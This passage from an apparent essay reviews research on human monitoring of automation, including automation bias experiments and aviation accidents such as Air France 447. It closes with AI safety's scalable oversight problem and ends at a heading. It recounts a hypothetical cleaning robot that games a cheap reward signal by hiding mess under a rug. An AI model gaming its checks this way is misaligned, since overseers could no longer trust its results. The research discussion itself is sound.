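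Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a remedy much like the short spell of manual control that Bainbridge suggested for every shift. Partway through a similar simulation, they handed the automated task back to participants for ten minutes and then automated it again. These participants afterwards detected significantly more failures than those whose task had stayed automated. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* simulates the effect on a computer and also describes returning control intermittently as a way to prevent complacency. Bainbridge had wanted manual practice mainly to preserve skill, but in the 1996 experiment it improved monitoring.

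### Slower to take over

Even after noticing a failure, an operator who has been watching the automation intervenes more slowly and less well than one who has been doing the task. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley, an engineer who developed much of the research on situation awareness, studied it with Esin Kiris. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists, and then made the system fail (Endsley and Kiris, 1995).

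Participants took longer to make decisions after the expert system failed, and the delay was associated with low situation awareness. How much awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including lapses of vigilance and changes in the feedback operators received. They concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people read an answer instead of working it out. This is close to Bainbridge's argument about working storage, since a person who has only read the machine's conclusions has made no predictions or plans of their own.

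The experiment also separates this loss from the loss of skill. Participants in a short laboratory study do not have time to forget skills built up over years, so a person can be slow to take over while still knowing how to do the job.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) studied the effects of automating different parts of a task. They divided control into monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, then assigned each function to the person, the computer or both. Thirty participants worked at various levels of automation, which occasionally failed. Having the computer carry out the chosen option helped most during normal operation but made recovery worse when the automation failed. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did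 so alone.

Participants had better situation awareness and a lower workload when the computer selected the option. This doesn't fit the rule that more automation always makes people less aware. Perhaps people who no longer have to choose have more attention left to follow events.

### Errors of omission and commission

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA, studied automation that gives advice. They used the term "automation bias" for two kinds of mistake. An error of omission is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, and an error of commission is following automated advice when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

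In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students fly a simple simulator, half of them with a computerised monitoring aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the procedure in detail. The students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button as their aircraft passed points on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. They encountered 100 such events over eight trials of just over eight minutes each. The aid announced the events and told its users what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive on another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

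Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3 percent). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or about 65 percent. Nearly a quarter followed all six, although they could have seen the mistake by glancing at an instrument they knew to be accurate.

These numbers became well known. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) presented them as a warning about cockpit design, and the published abstract states that participants without the aid outperformed those with it. But Skitka's report also shows that the aided students got more of the 100 events right overall. The table below combines its averages. The unaided figure for the wrong directives is that group's total minus the other two rows.

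| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| Gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 | about −3.9 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The aid helped the students respond correctly to about 11 more events when it worked, but they got about 6 more wrong when it failed. It was worth having if all mistakes mattered equally. If a mistake when the aid failed did more than about 1.8 times as much damage as an ordinary one, the students would have been better off without it. In a real cockpit, such mistakes might do more or less damage than that, depending on which events the warning systems fail to catch.

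The students underestimated the aid, which suggests that excessive trust was not to blame. They guessed that it announced 81 percent of events and gave correct directives 82 percent of the time, but both figures were actually 94 percent. They followed most of the wrong directives even though they believed that nearly one directive in five was wrong. The aid did not significantly improve their performance on their other task, tracking, and they rated the work as just as hard as the unaided students did.

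Skitka found more errors among students who thought the aid made them more accurate and let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map. She compared this with social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. The correlation doesn't show whether these beliefs came before the errors, since a student who has stopped checking the gauges may afterwards describe them as the computer's job.

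Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. During their preparation, the pilots had been reminded of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

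### Warnings, partners and accountability

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person would catch what the first one missed. They had 48 students work alone and another 96 work in pairs on a shorter version of the same task. In each pair, the pilot flew and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot shared the monitoring and did multiplication problems. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's directives, told another that they had to, and taught a third about both kinds of error and how to avoid them. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" also appeared beside every directive.

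Pairs missed as many events and followed as many wrong directives as people working alone. The "Verify" prompt made no difference. Participants who had learned about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for those told only that they could check and 3.31 for those told that they must. None of the measures reduced errors of omission. This may be because participants could check a directive when it appeared, but had no cue to check when the automation missed an event.

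Making people answer for their performance had mixed results. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the same three researchers reported that students made fewer errors of both kinds if they expected to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect. They then reanalyzed the data and found that pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other cues, and made fewer errors.

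The finding about felt accountability does not establish that the feeling makes pilots check more. The experimenters did not create the feeling, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Imposed accountability may have failed because professional pilots already consider themselves responsible for their aircraft, so an experimenter has little to add. Students start without this habit. If that is right, telling an experienced supervisor that they are responsible for a machine's mistakes will do little to help them find those mistakes.

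The pilots were also likely to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. A supervisor's claim to have checked is therefore poor evidence that they did.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Complacency and automation bias both involve relying on a machine too much. Parasuraman and Victor Riley, an engineer at Honeywell, placed them in a wider scheme in *Humans and Automation* (1997). They used "misuse" for overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions, and "disuse" for neglecting automation that would help. They called it "abuse" when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, which leaves the operator with whatever tasks remain, as Bainbridge had complained. Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse can lead operators into misuse and disuse.

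They traced much disuse to false alarms, which designers often fail to foresee because they ignore how rare the fault is. Let p be the probability of a fault at any check, H the share of faults that set off the alarm, and F the share of fault-free checks that set it off. The probability that an alarm is genuine is then

P(fault | alarm) = Hp / (Hp + F(1 − p)).

Suppose, hypothetically, that a fault is present in one of every 1,000 checks, and that the alarm catches 99 percent of faults but also goes off in 1 percent of fault-free checks. In 100,000 checks there will be 100 faults, 99 genuine alarms and 999 false ones. Only about one alarm in eleven is genuine, so the operator learns that most alarms are false. The designer can reduce false alarms by making the alarm less sensitive, but it will then miss more faults.

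This is a problem for Bainbridge's main answer to poor monitoring, which was to use an alarm. People are worst at noticing rare faults by themselves, and when a fault is rare, most warnings from even a good alarm are false.

### Is complacency an explanation?

By 2000 some human factors researchers thought that the word "complacency" was being applied too broadly. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missing a failure does not show that a person was complacent. Someone with several things to watch can't look at all of them constantly, and ought to look less often at those that seldom go wrong. Even someone who monitored perfectly would sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurred. To show complacency, an experimenter has to work out how often the person should have looked and then show that they looked less often.

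A simple model illustrates the point. Suppose each check costs c, failures occur at an average rate of λ per minute, and a failure does damage D for every minute that it goes unnoticed. If the person checks every T minutes, a failure waits T/2 minutes on average before they find it. The total cost per minute is about

c/T + λDT/2,

which is lowest when

T = √(2c/λD).

If c is 1, D is 2 and failures come every 100 minutes on average, the best interval between checks is 10 minutes. If engineers improve the machine until failures come every 10,000 minutes on average, the best interval is 100 minutes. Each failure then goes unnoticed for an average of 50 minutes instead of 5, and an investigator who looks only at that failure will see an operator who had not checked for a long time. But the operator is following the model, and total damage has fallen by nine-tenths because failures are 100 times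 rarer.

The model assumes that the operator knows how often the machine fails and how serious a failure would be, but people who supervise a new system may know neither. The model also fits some of the experimental results badly. It implies that people should check consistently poor automation often, yet Parasuraman and colleagues included such automation in the condition that produced complacency. The students in Skitka's study believed that their aid was often wrong, had accurate gauges on the same screen, and did no better at the tracking task by ignoring them. They may still have been saving effort for some purpose that the experimenters did not measure, but the same defence of the model could be made for almost any result.

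Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued more broadly in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that explaining an error as complacency, like explaining it as loss of situation awareness, often replaces one label with another. An investigator concludes that a crew was complacent because they did not check an instrument, but the missed check is the only evidence of complacency. The word implies that a mental state caused the omission but does not break that state down into anything investigators could measure separately. No finding could therefore disprove the explanation, and investigators can apply it to almost any accident.

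Alberdi and colleagues (2009) objected to the related term "over-reliance", arguing that it misrepresents why people make errors with computer support and so leads organisations to the wrong remedies. People may make the same error for several reasons, and training doesn't address all of them, but training and new procedures look like the obvious response when the error is attributed to relying too much on an aid.

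Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to Dekker and Hollnagel in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They wrote that researchers could measure these constructs through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, separately from how well the person performed. In a situation awareness test, the experimenter can freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask where the other aircraft are. Awareness can differ from performance because someone may answer badly and still avoid a collision by luck. Researchers can also use eye-tracking to record whether a person looked at a display before missing the failure shown on it.

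This answers the charge of circularity for experiments designed in that way, but not for accident reports that infer complacency from the accident. Eye-tracking alone does not answer Moray and Inagaki's objection, because a person who looks less at an automated system than at a manual one may be looking the right amount at both. The experiments show convincingly that people monitor automation less and miss failures as a result, but they are less convincing about whether those people are making a mistake, given everything else they have to do.

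If operators check too little by their own standards, better training or information about the automation's reliability may help. If they check as much as their workload justifies but still miss too many failures, the organisation has to reduce their other work or make the failures easier to see.

### Attention as the common cause

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and argued that the two overlap, with attention central to both. On their account, a person with several tasks gives less attention to the automated one. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the person learns to give it even less, until a failure corrects them. Automated advice can also draw attention away from contrary evidence, so that a person doesn't look at it or looks without taking it in.

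This account makes the pilots' false memories easier to understand, because people who do not pay proper attention to something can fill the gap with what they expected. It may also explain why accident investigators find the same lapses in capable, well-motivated people. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

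They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiment with crews supports this in the sense that training did not eliminate the bias. Students who knew about it still followed more than two of the six wrong directives. But they made about a third fewer errors of commission than students who learned only that they could check. An organisation might reasonably pay for that improvement, provided it does not then remove other safeguards.

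### Routine gains and losses on failure

The experiments produced different estimates of how much performance suffers when automation fails, partly because they automated different things. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that had varied what they called the degree of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work at one stage of a task or takes over later stages. For example, software that highlights aircraft on a converging course helps analyze information. If it also recommends which aircraft should turn, it helps select the action, which is a later stage.

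With a higher degree of automation, people and machines together performed better in routine conditions, and workload tended to fall. When the automation failed, performance and situation awareness were worse. These losses seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that a given division of work can serve routine performance or readiness for failure, but not both.

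The meta-analysis summarised effects by their statistical significance, so it gives better evidence of the direction of the trade-off than of its size. A designer would need to know the size to decide whether a more reliable machine is safer overall. The boundary between analysis and selection is also an average across experiments, and not every experiment fits it. In Endsley and Kaber's study, people were more aware of the situation when the computer made the selection.

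Wickens called the pattern the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. Endsley stated a stronger version, the automation conundrum, and repeated it in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). According to the conundrum, the more automation a system has and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to have the information they need and be able to take over. She adds that people are bad at noticing when this has happened to them. Her meta-analysis of 37 studies found a very poor correlation between how aware people thought they were and how aware they were on objective measures. An operator who has lost track of a system may therefore see no reason to pay more attention to it.

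### When the person adds little

A company that has a person check an accurate machine presumably hopes the two will do better together than the machine would alone. In Skitka's experiment, they barely did. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, and the students who used it got an average of 88.67 right. Anyone who used the gauges and map perfectly would have gotten all 100.

The small total combines two larger effects. On average, the students corrected 5.64 of the aid's 12 failures but got 4.97 of the other 88 events wrong after a correct prompt. As a machine becomes more accurate, its supervisor has fewer failures to correct and more correct results to spoil. A supervisor who continues to correct the same share of failures and spoil the same share of correct results will therefore make the results worse once the machine is accurate enough. In this experiment, that would happen once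 the aid was right on more than about 89 percent of events.

Research on decision aids that use machine learning has found similarly disappointing results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding a human reviewer to an accurate system therefore does not guarantee a more accurate result. The finding does not show that people make AI worse, because in some experiments the person was the better of the two.

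Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three increasingly demanding things that human oversight might achieve: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and combining with it so well that the two outperform either alone. They write that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are among those now extending the laboratory findings to AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

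### What the experiments left untested

Bainbridge was right that people are poor at catching the failures of a machine they rely on, at least when they have other work to do. She was also right that they take over more slowly when they have not been actively following the task. Different laboratories found both effects in students and professionals, and sometimes reduced them by changing the conditions. There is also support for her claim that people monitor worse when the machine is more reliable, though the size of the effect depends on their other tasks and on whether the machine's performance is steady. People whose only task was monitoring did it very well for half an hour at a time, which is further evidence that she went too far in calling it humanly impossible.

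Laboratory experiments were much less suited to testing Bainbridge's claims about skill. She predicted that operators would lose abilities over years of watching automation, and that a later generation would never acquire them. A student who learns a simulator in ten minutes has no long-practised ability to lose, and an experiment lasting a few hours cannot follow a workforce until its experienced members retire. Evidence for those claims has to come from people who have used automation for much of their working lives, such as airline pilots. Her suggestion that the most successful systems need the greatest investment in training also went largely untested in these experiments.

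Researchers studied the "impossible task" least. Bainbridge's operator lacks a reliable standard for judging the computer's decisions, but Skitka's students had gauges and a map that the experimenters guaranteed were accurate. The pilots could check five other signs of an engine fire. In both cases, as with Mackworth's clock, the person could have recognised the error by looking. Experimenters designed the tasks this way because a missed error shows a lapse of attention only if the person could have seen it. To test the impossible task, they would have had to remove the gauges and ask people to supervise decisions that they could not judge even with their full attention.

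## 1988 to 2026: skill loss, accidents and remedies in aviation

Airline pilots offer the best test of Bainbridge's claims about skill. They learn to fly by hand, and many then spend most of their careers supervising computers. When something goes wrong, investigators can often reconstruct what happened second by second.

By 1988, when airlines began flying the Airbus A320, cockpit computers could do far more than hold an altitude. The autopilot and autothrottle work the controls. A flight director calculates and displays the control movements needed, so even a pilot who is flying by hand may only be following a computer's instructions. Before departure, pilots enter the whole route into a flight management computer, which then tracks the aircraft's position and starts each new leg by itself. Another system detects faults and recommends what to do about many of them. According to *The Retention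 of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), pilots can treat navigation with such a computer as a "once-and-done" programming exercise. Airlines still expect pilots to follow along, for instance by making their own rough calculation of when to begin the descent.

The computers also changed how two pilots work together. Traditionally, one flies while the other monitors, but programming problems tend to draw in both, according to work by Charles Billings summarised in *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019). In one incident report, a pilot wrote that "no one looks outside" and described a crew missing an assigned altitude by 1,000 feet while the captain was programming the computer.

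### Mode confusion

An automatic flight system has many modes, and the same setting can have different effects in different modes. In mode confusion, a pilot believes the system is in one mode when it is in another. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied the problem in airline cockpits, called it an automation surprise when the aircraft then did something the crew did not expect. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, they accept that automated cockpits brought economic and safety benefits, but describe new and sometimes surprising problems that came with the automation.

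On the early A320, pilots could set a descent either as an angle or as a vertical speed. Gawron lists three cases in which crews apparently mixed up the two. In July 1988 an A320 near Gatwick almost landed three miles short because it was in vertical speed mode when the crew intended a three-degree path. In June 1990 a pilot approaching San Diego set 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3.0 degrees and caught the error only after the aircraft had descended well below its proper path. In January 1992 an Air Inter crew approaching Strasbourg seems to have selected 3,300 feet per minute instead of 3.3 degrees, and the aircraft crashed.

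The size of the error follows from

vertical speed = ground speed × tan(descent angle).

At a ground speed of 140 knots, an angle of 3.3 degrees produces a descent rate of about 820 feet per minute. A setting of 3,300 feet per minute is four times as fast.

Bainbridge describes an operator who watches for a machine that has stopped working correctly, but these aircraft flew exactly as they had been set to fly. A pilot could catch the mistake only by comparing the descent with the path the crew had intended, because checking it against the setting would have shown nothing wrong.

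Crews sometimes found themselves working against a mode they did not know they had selected. Near Nagoya in 1994, a China Airlines crew inadvertently triggered go-around mode, which makes an aircraft abandon its landing and climb. They pushed the nose down to stay on the approach, then engaged the autopilot, which was still in go-around mode and trimmed the nose up. The aircraft stalled and crashed. In 1991, an Interflug crew near Moscow had struggled with an autopilot in a similar way, but regained control after several extreme swings of the nose.

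In 1995 Funk, Lyall and Riley classified complaints about cockpit automation from published research, accident and incident reports, and a survey of experts. In their results, which Gawron reproduces, poorly designed displays made up 13 percent of the citations and the loss of manual skills 4 percent. Skill loss was thus a small part of what worried the industry at the time, though what people complained about may differ from what causes accidents.

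### What pilots kept and what they lost

Casner and colleagues tested which skills airline pilots retain. They recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of 17,844 flying hours, for about five hours in a simulator at NASA. Each pilot flew with different amounts of automation, alongside a copilot who carried out routine tasks but gave no advice. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether the pilot was thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something else.

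The pilots could still fly arrivals and approaches by hand without making significantly more errors, even though only 2 of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. They sometimes had more trouble with partial automation than with none. When they abandoned a landing and climbed away, they strayed from the assigned speed on 38 percent of occasions with the flight director and autothrottle on, and on 6 percent with the flight director off.

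The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer. All but one could still tune the older radio equipment, but they struggled to keep track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three descended below the permitted minimum height, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of these errors.

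The experimenters also secretly disabled the system that would have announced instrument failures, then made instruments fail. The airspeed failure affected every airspeed indicator, but during the other two failures, instruments elsewhere in the cockpit still showed correct readings.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the problem | What happened to the aircraft |
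|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from the assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from the assigned heading |
| All airspeed indicators | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

Almost every pilot noticed a problem, but many didn't identify it in time to avoid the consequences. After the airspeed failure, half of them set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

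These results support only part of Bainbridge's account of skill. She expected operators to lose their feel for how much to correct and when, but the pilots largely kept it. The kind of thinking she discussed under knowledge and working storage had declined. A 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer had found the same pattern in people who stopped flying altogether for four months.

The experiment cannot show how much skill any pilot had lost, because nobody had tested them earlier in their careers. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and set off more stall warnings after the airspeed failure (r = 0.76). Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had fallen out of the habit of keeping track of what the automation was doing, and that their skills decayed as a result. But a pilot whose mind tends to wander might also navigate badly for reasons other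 than skill loss.

The study also does not test Bainbridge's fear about later generations, because all 16 pilots said they had received considerable training in flying on basic instruments. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for future pilots if airlines and flying schools reduce that training.

### Air France 447

The airspeed failure in the simulator resembled the one that led to the crash of Air France flight 447 on 1 June 2009. According to the final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 216 passengers and 12 crew. It was cruising on autopilot at about 35,000 feet. The captain had left the cockpit at about 2.02 a.m. (UTC), and two copilots were at the controls.

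At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic thrust did too. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed shown on the left-hand display soon dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The flight controls switched from "normal law" to "alternate law", in which the computers no longer prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft. The copilot in the right-hand seat said that he had the controls, and pulled the nose up. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, his colleague said, "we've lost the speeds." The nose rose to 11 degrees, from 2.5 degrees in the cruise.

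The other copilot read out the warning messages in a disorganised way, then noticed that the aircraft was climbing and asked his colleague several times to descend. The copilot who was flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. By 2:10:36 the left-hand speed display was correct again, after 29 seconds of false readings.

At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, the angle of attack, is too steep. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but the copilot flying the aircraft selected full thrust and kept pulling up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. At 2:11:37 the other copilot took over the controls, but the first took them back almost immediately without saying so.

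The captain returned at about 2:11:42. Within seconds all the recorded speeds became invalid and the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. When the copilot who was flying later pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board. The BEA concluded that the crew never diagnosed the stall.

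Much of this fits Bainbridge's description of a sudden takeover. The copilots had 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning to understand the failure and steady an aircraft that now had fewer protections. The captain had under three minutes to make sense of a situation he had not seen develop. The crew also had less recent practice than one would expect from their hours. In the previous six months, the captain had flown 346 hours but made only 18 landings, while the copilot in the left-hand seat had flown 204 hours and made nine.

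Poor monitoring explains much less of the accident. In the minutes before the failure, the copilots discussed the temperature, warned the cabin crew about turbulence, turned slightly to the left and slowed down. The laboratory experiments on complacency measured whether people noticed a failure. This crew noticed the loss of airspeed readings almost at once but could not interpret it.

The ironies do not explain why the probes failed. Airbus and Air France already knew the probes were deficient and had begun modifying aircraft two days before the accident, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, had analysed earlier icing events and decided not to make the change compulsory. Lost skill also does not explain why the stall warning stopped during the stall and returned when the pilot did the right thing. The sidesticks may have added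 to the confusion, because neither copilot could feel how the other was moving his. In a 1999 survey that Gawron describes, experts on cockpit automation strongly agreed that uncoupled sidesticks reduce pilots' awareness of each other's inputs.

Crews can also lose control after false airspeed readings without having spent hours watching an autopilot. In 1996 a Birgenair crew lost control of a Boeing 757 while climbing out of Puerto Plata, in the Dominican Republic, with unreliable airspeed readings, possibly from a blocked pitot tube. They received an overspeed warning followed shortly by a stall warning. No one knows whether pilots with more manual practice would have saved the Air France flight. Bainbridge's argument helps explain why the copilots were badly placed to deal with the failure, but it does not establish that automation caused the crash.

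### Accident lists and accident rates

*Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites Gawron's report for 26 automation-related accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013, in which pilots had serious difficulty understanding and working with the automation. Gawron's table has 26 entries, but it presents them as examples of incidents and accidents, so it doesn't show how often such problems occur. In seven, the crew recovered or broke off the approach without a crash, and another was an Airbus test flight. All but two date from 1996 or earlier, largely because Gawron drew on a 1996 report to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The table also omits Air France 447.

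A list of accidents also leaves out the flights on which automation prevented one. Flying became safer over much of the same period. According to official US figures in *Prioritizing Mitigations in Flight Path Management Accidents*, the risk of a major accident fell from 0.329 per million flight hours in 1990 (about one every 3 million hours) to 0.111 in 2009 (about one every 9 million). The cover of AeroSafety World (2014) described the 2013 jet crash rate as near an all-time low, alongside a headline about the vulnerabilities of automation.

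Automation probably deserves some of the credit. Antonio Chialastri, in *Automation in Aviation*, a book chapter with the same title as Gawron's report, calls it one of the driving forces behind the improvement. But aircraft, training and air traffic control also changed over those years, and their effects can't be separated using the falling accident rate alone. *A comparison of automation and mechanical related accidents in air carrier operations* applied regression to US accident data for 1983 to 1999 and found that mechanical problems made a statistically significant contribution to the total number of accidents (p = 0.042), but automation problems did not. With so few years of data, the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect of automation.

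All of this is consistent with Bainbridge, since a large enough drop in failures can outweigh poorer handling of those that remain. But given the accident rates, the ironies are not evidence that airlines would be safer with less automation. Showing that would require comparing similar flights with different amounts of automation, and counting the accidents automation prevented as well as those it caused.

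### What airlines and regulators tried

The obvious remedy for lost practice is more manual flying. The FAA's rules require airlines to train pilots in it, according to a paper submitted to the 40th Assembly of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. The Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which analysed safety and operational data for the FAA, made 18 recommendations on how crews manage an aircraft's flight path with modern cockpit systems. ICAO's Flight Operations Panel was still discussing automation dependency in 2025, according to IFATCA (2026), the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations.

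Casner's results suggest that hand flying is an incomplete remedy, because it mostly exercises the skills that pilots retain best. A pilot who follows the flight director by hand does not have to navigate or work out which instrument is wrong. Of the 16 pilots, 11 at least sometimes practised this way, but none practised navigating without the flight management computer. Casner and colleagues recommended more practice on basic instruments and more frequent practice in navigation and diagnosis.

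Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that some pilots also leave the automation on because they fear that a clumsy manoeuvre will set off an alert in their airline's flight data monitoring. Airlines use that monitoring to find unsafe flying, but it discourages these pilots from practising manual flying, which is itself a safety measure. At one large airline, 30 percent of pilots used the rudder excessively and repeatedly after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. This could be a sign of lost skill, but without comparable data from earlier years it does not show a decline.

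Simulators let pilots practise failures that would be too dangerous in a real aircraft. But in Casner's study, the seven pilots who at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better on the instrument failures than the other nine. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. The comparison is too small to show that simulator training does not work, and it relies on the pilots' own accounts of their training, but it does give a reason to vary the failures that pilots practise. The captain of Air France 447 had done an unreliable-airspeed exercise in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season.

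Under crew procedures, pilots cross-check the computer and each other. Casner and colleagues thought that more active monitoring might preserve the skills that pilots were losing, but doubted that people could get much better at watching a system that seldom fails. Procedures can also be wrong. In 1994 the flaps of a Dragonair A320 jammed near Hong Kong. The crew followed the published landing instructions, which called for a setting that made the aircraft more likely to roll from side to side under autopilot. They landed after three failed approaches, and the aircraft ran off the side of the runway. Indian Airlines had experienced a similar incident in November 1993, and Airbus issued a bulletin changing the instruction.

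Incident reports can reveal such a fault before it kills anyone. The United States has a voluntary, confidential reporting system that does not punish the people who use it. The FAA's 1996 team drew on its reports and on accident and incident records, and found incorrect settings in 28 percent of reports but a lack of mode awareness in only 6 percent. The team had expected more mode problems, and noted that pilots have difficulty reporting what they were unaware of. A reporting system will therefore tend to undercount cases where the crew never realised what the automation was doing. Someone also has to act on a warning in time. The San Diego incident came 19 months before the Strasbourg crash.

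### Researchers' verdicts on the field

Baxter and colleagues reviewed three fields that depend heavily on technology and concluded that faster, more reliable machines had not removed the ironies. They also found new ones. In cloud computing, for example, cheap computing power makes it easy for developers to bypass company procedures, which can make systems less dependable. Much like Bainbridge, they concluded that the more people depend on technology, the more they need skilled and practised operators as a last defence. They relied on published cases, so they could not say how widespread the problems were.

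In 2017, Barry Strauch also judged the ironies unresolved. His judgement is compatible with the fall in accidents, because he was asking whether the operator's difficulties had gone away. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites his point that organisations often neglect training in automation.

In *The ironies of human factors*, Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker apply Bainbridge's argument to the remedies themselves. They object to treating people as unreliable machine parts, a habit they trace to Paul Fitts, when people's adaptations keep systems working. In one hospital study they cite, operating-room staff had to go through an elaborate set-up before each procedure so that new monitoring equipment would show what they needed, and they came to call the rearranged display the "normal" screen.

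Their main aviation example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two fatal accidents. Boeing insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no additional training. It had added software that could push the nose down, to smooth out differences between the MAX and older models, but neither pilots nor airlines knew about it. Pilots therefore had no chance to prepare for the software failing, and no procedure could have told them everything they needed to do.

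The example supports the claim that people sometimes have to go beyond their instructions, but Air France 447 fits that claim poorly. A suitable procedure for unreliable airspeed already existed, and the BEA listed the crew's failure to connect it with the loss of speed readings among the events that led to the accident. Hollnagel and Dekker do not show how often departing from procedure saves an aircraft and how often it endangers one. Pilots need to follow a procedure when it fits and improvise when it does not, so they first have to recognise which situation they are in, the skill in which Casner's pilots were weakest.

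## 2016 to 2026: how AI safety researchers came to scalable oversight

The faults in Casner's simulator were ones that a pilot could diagnose, whereas scalable oversight now mostly concerns work that people may be unable to judge however much they practise. The original difficulty was a lack of time. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which posed the problem in 2016, assumed that a person could judge an AI system's work well by spending long enough on it, but that this would take too long to do often.

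### Feedback that costs too much

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five research problems concerning accidents, defined as unintended harm from machine learning systems. Its running example was an office-cleaning robot that learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting its behaviour to earn more reward. Ideally the reward would reflect how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. But training requires too many attempts for the user to inspect each one that closely, so developers have to use a signal that is quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained on that signal might learn to hide the mess under a rug.

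Their main proposal was to make better use of the little attention people can spare. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the system sees its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts and has to learn which easily checked signals predict that reward, and when. The robot might learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" usually matches a detailed inspection, and later that a check for visible dirt is nearly as good. Hiding dirt would still be a bad strategy, because the occasional inspection would expose it. Amodei and colleagues suggested starting with very simple control tasks and showing the system its reward on a random 10 percent of attempts.

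The judge in this account is competent but short of time. The paper also considers having a person check any risky action before the system takes it, but warns that there may be too many to check, or that the system may have to act too fast for anyone to judge them. Norbert Wiener had made the same point about speed in 1960.

### Work beyond the judge's ability

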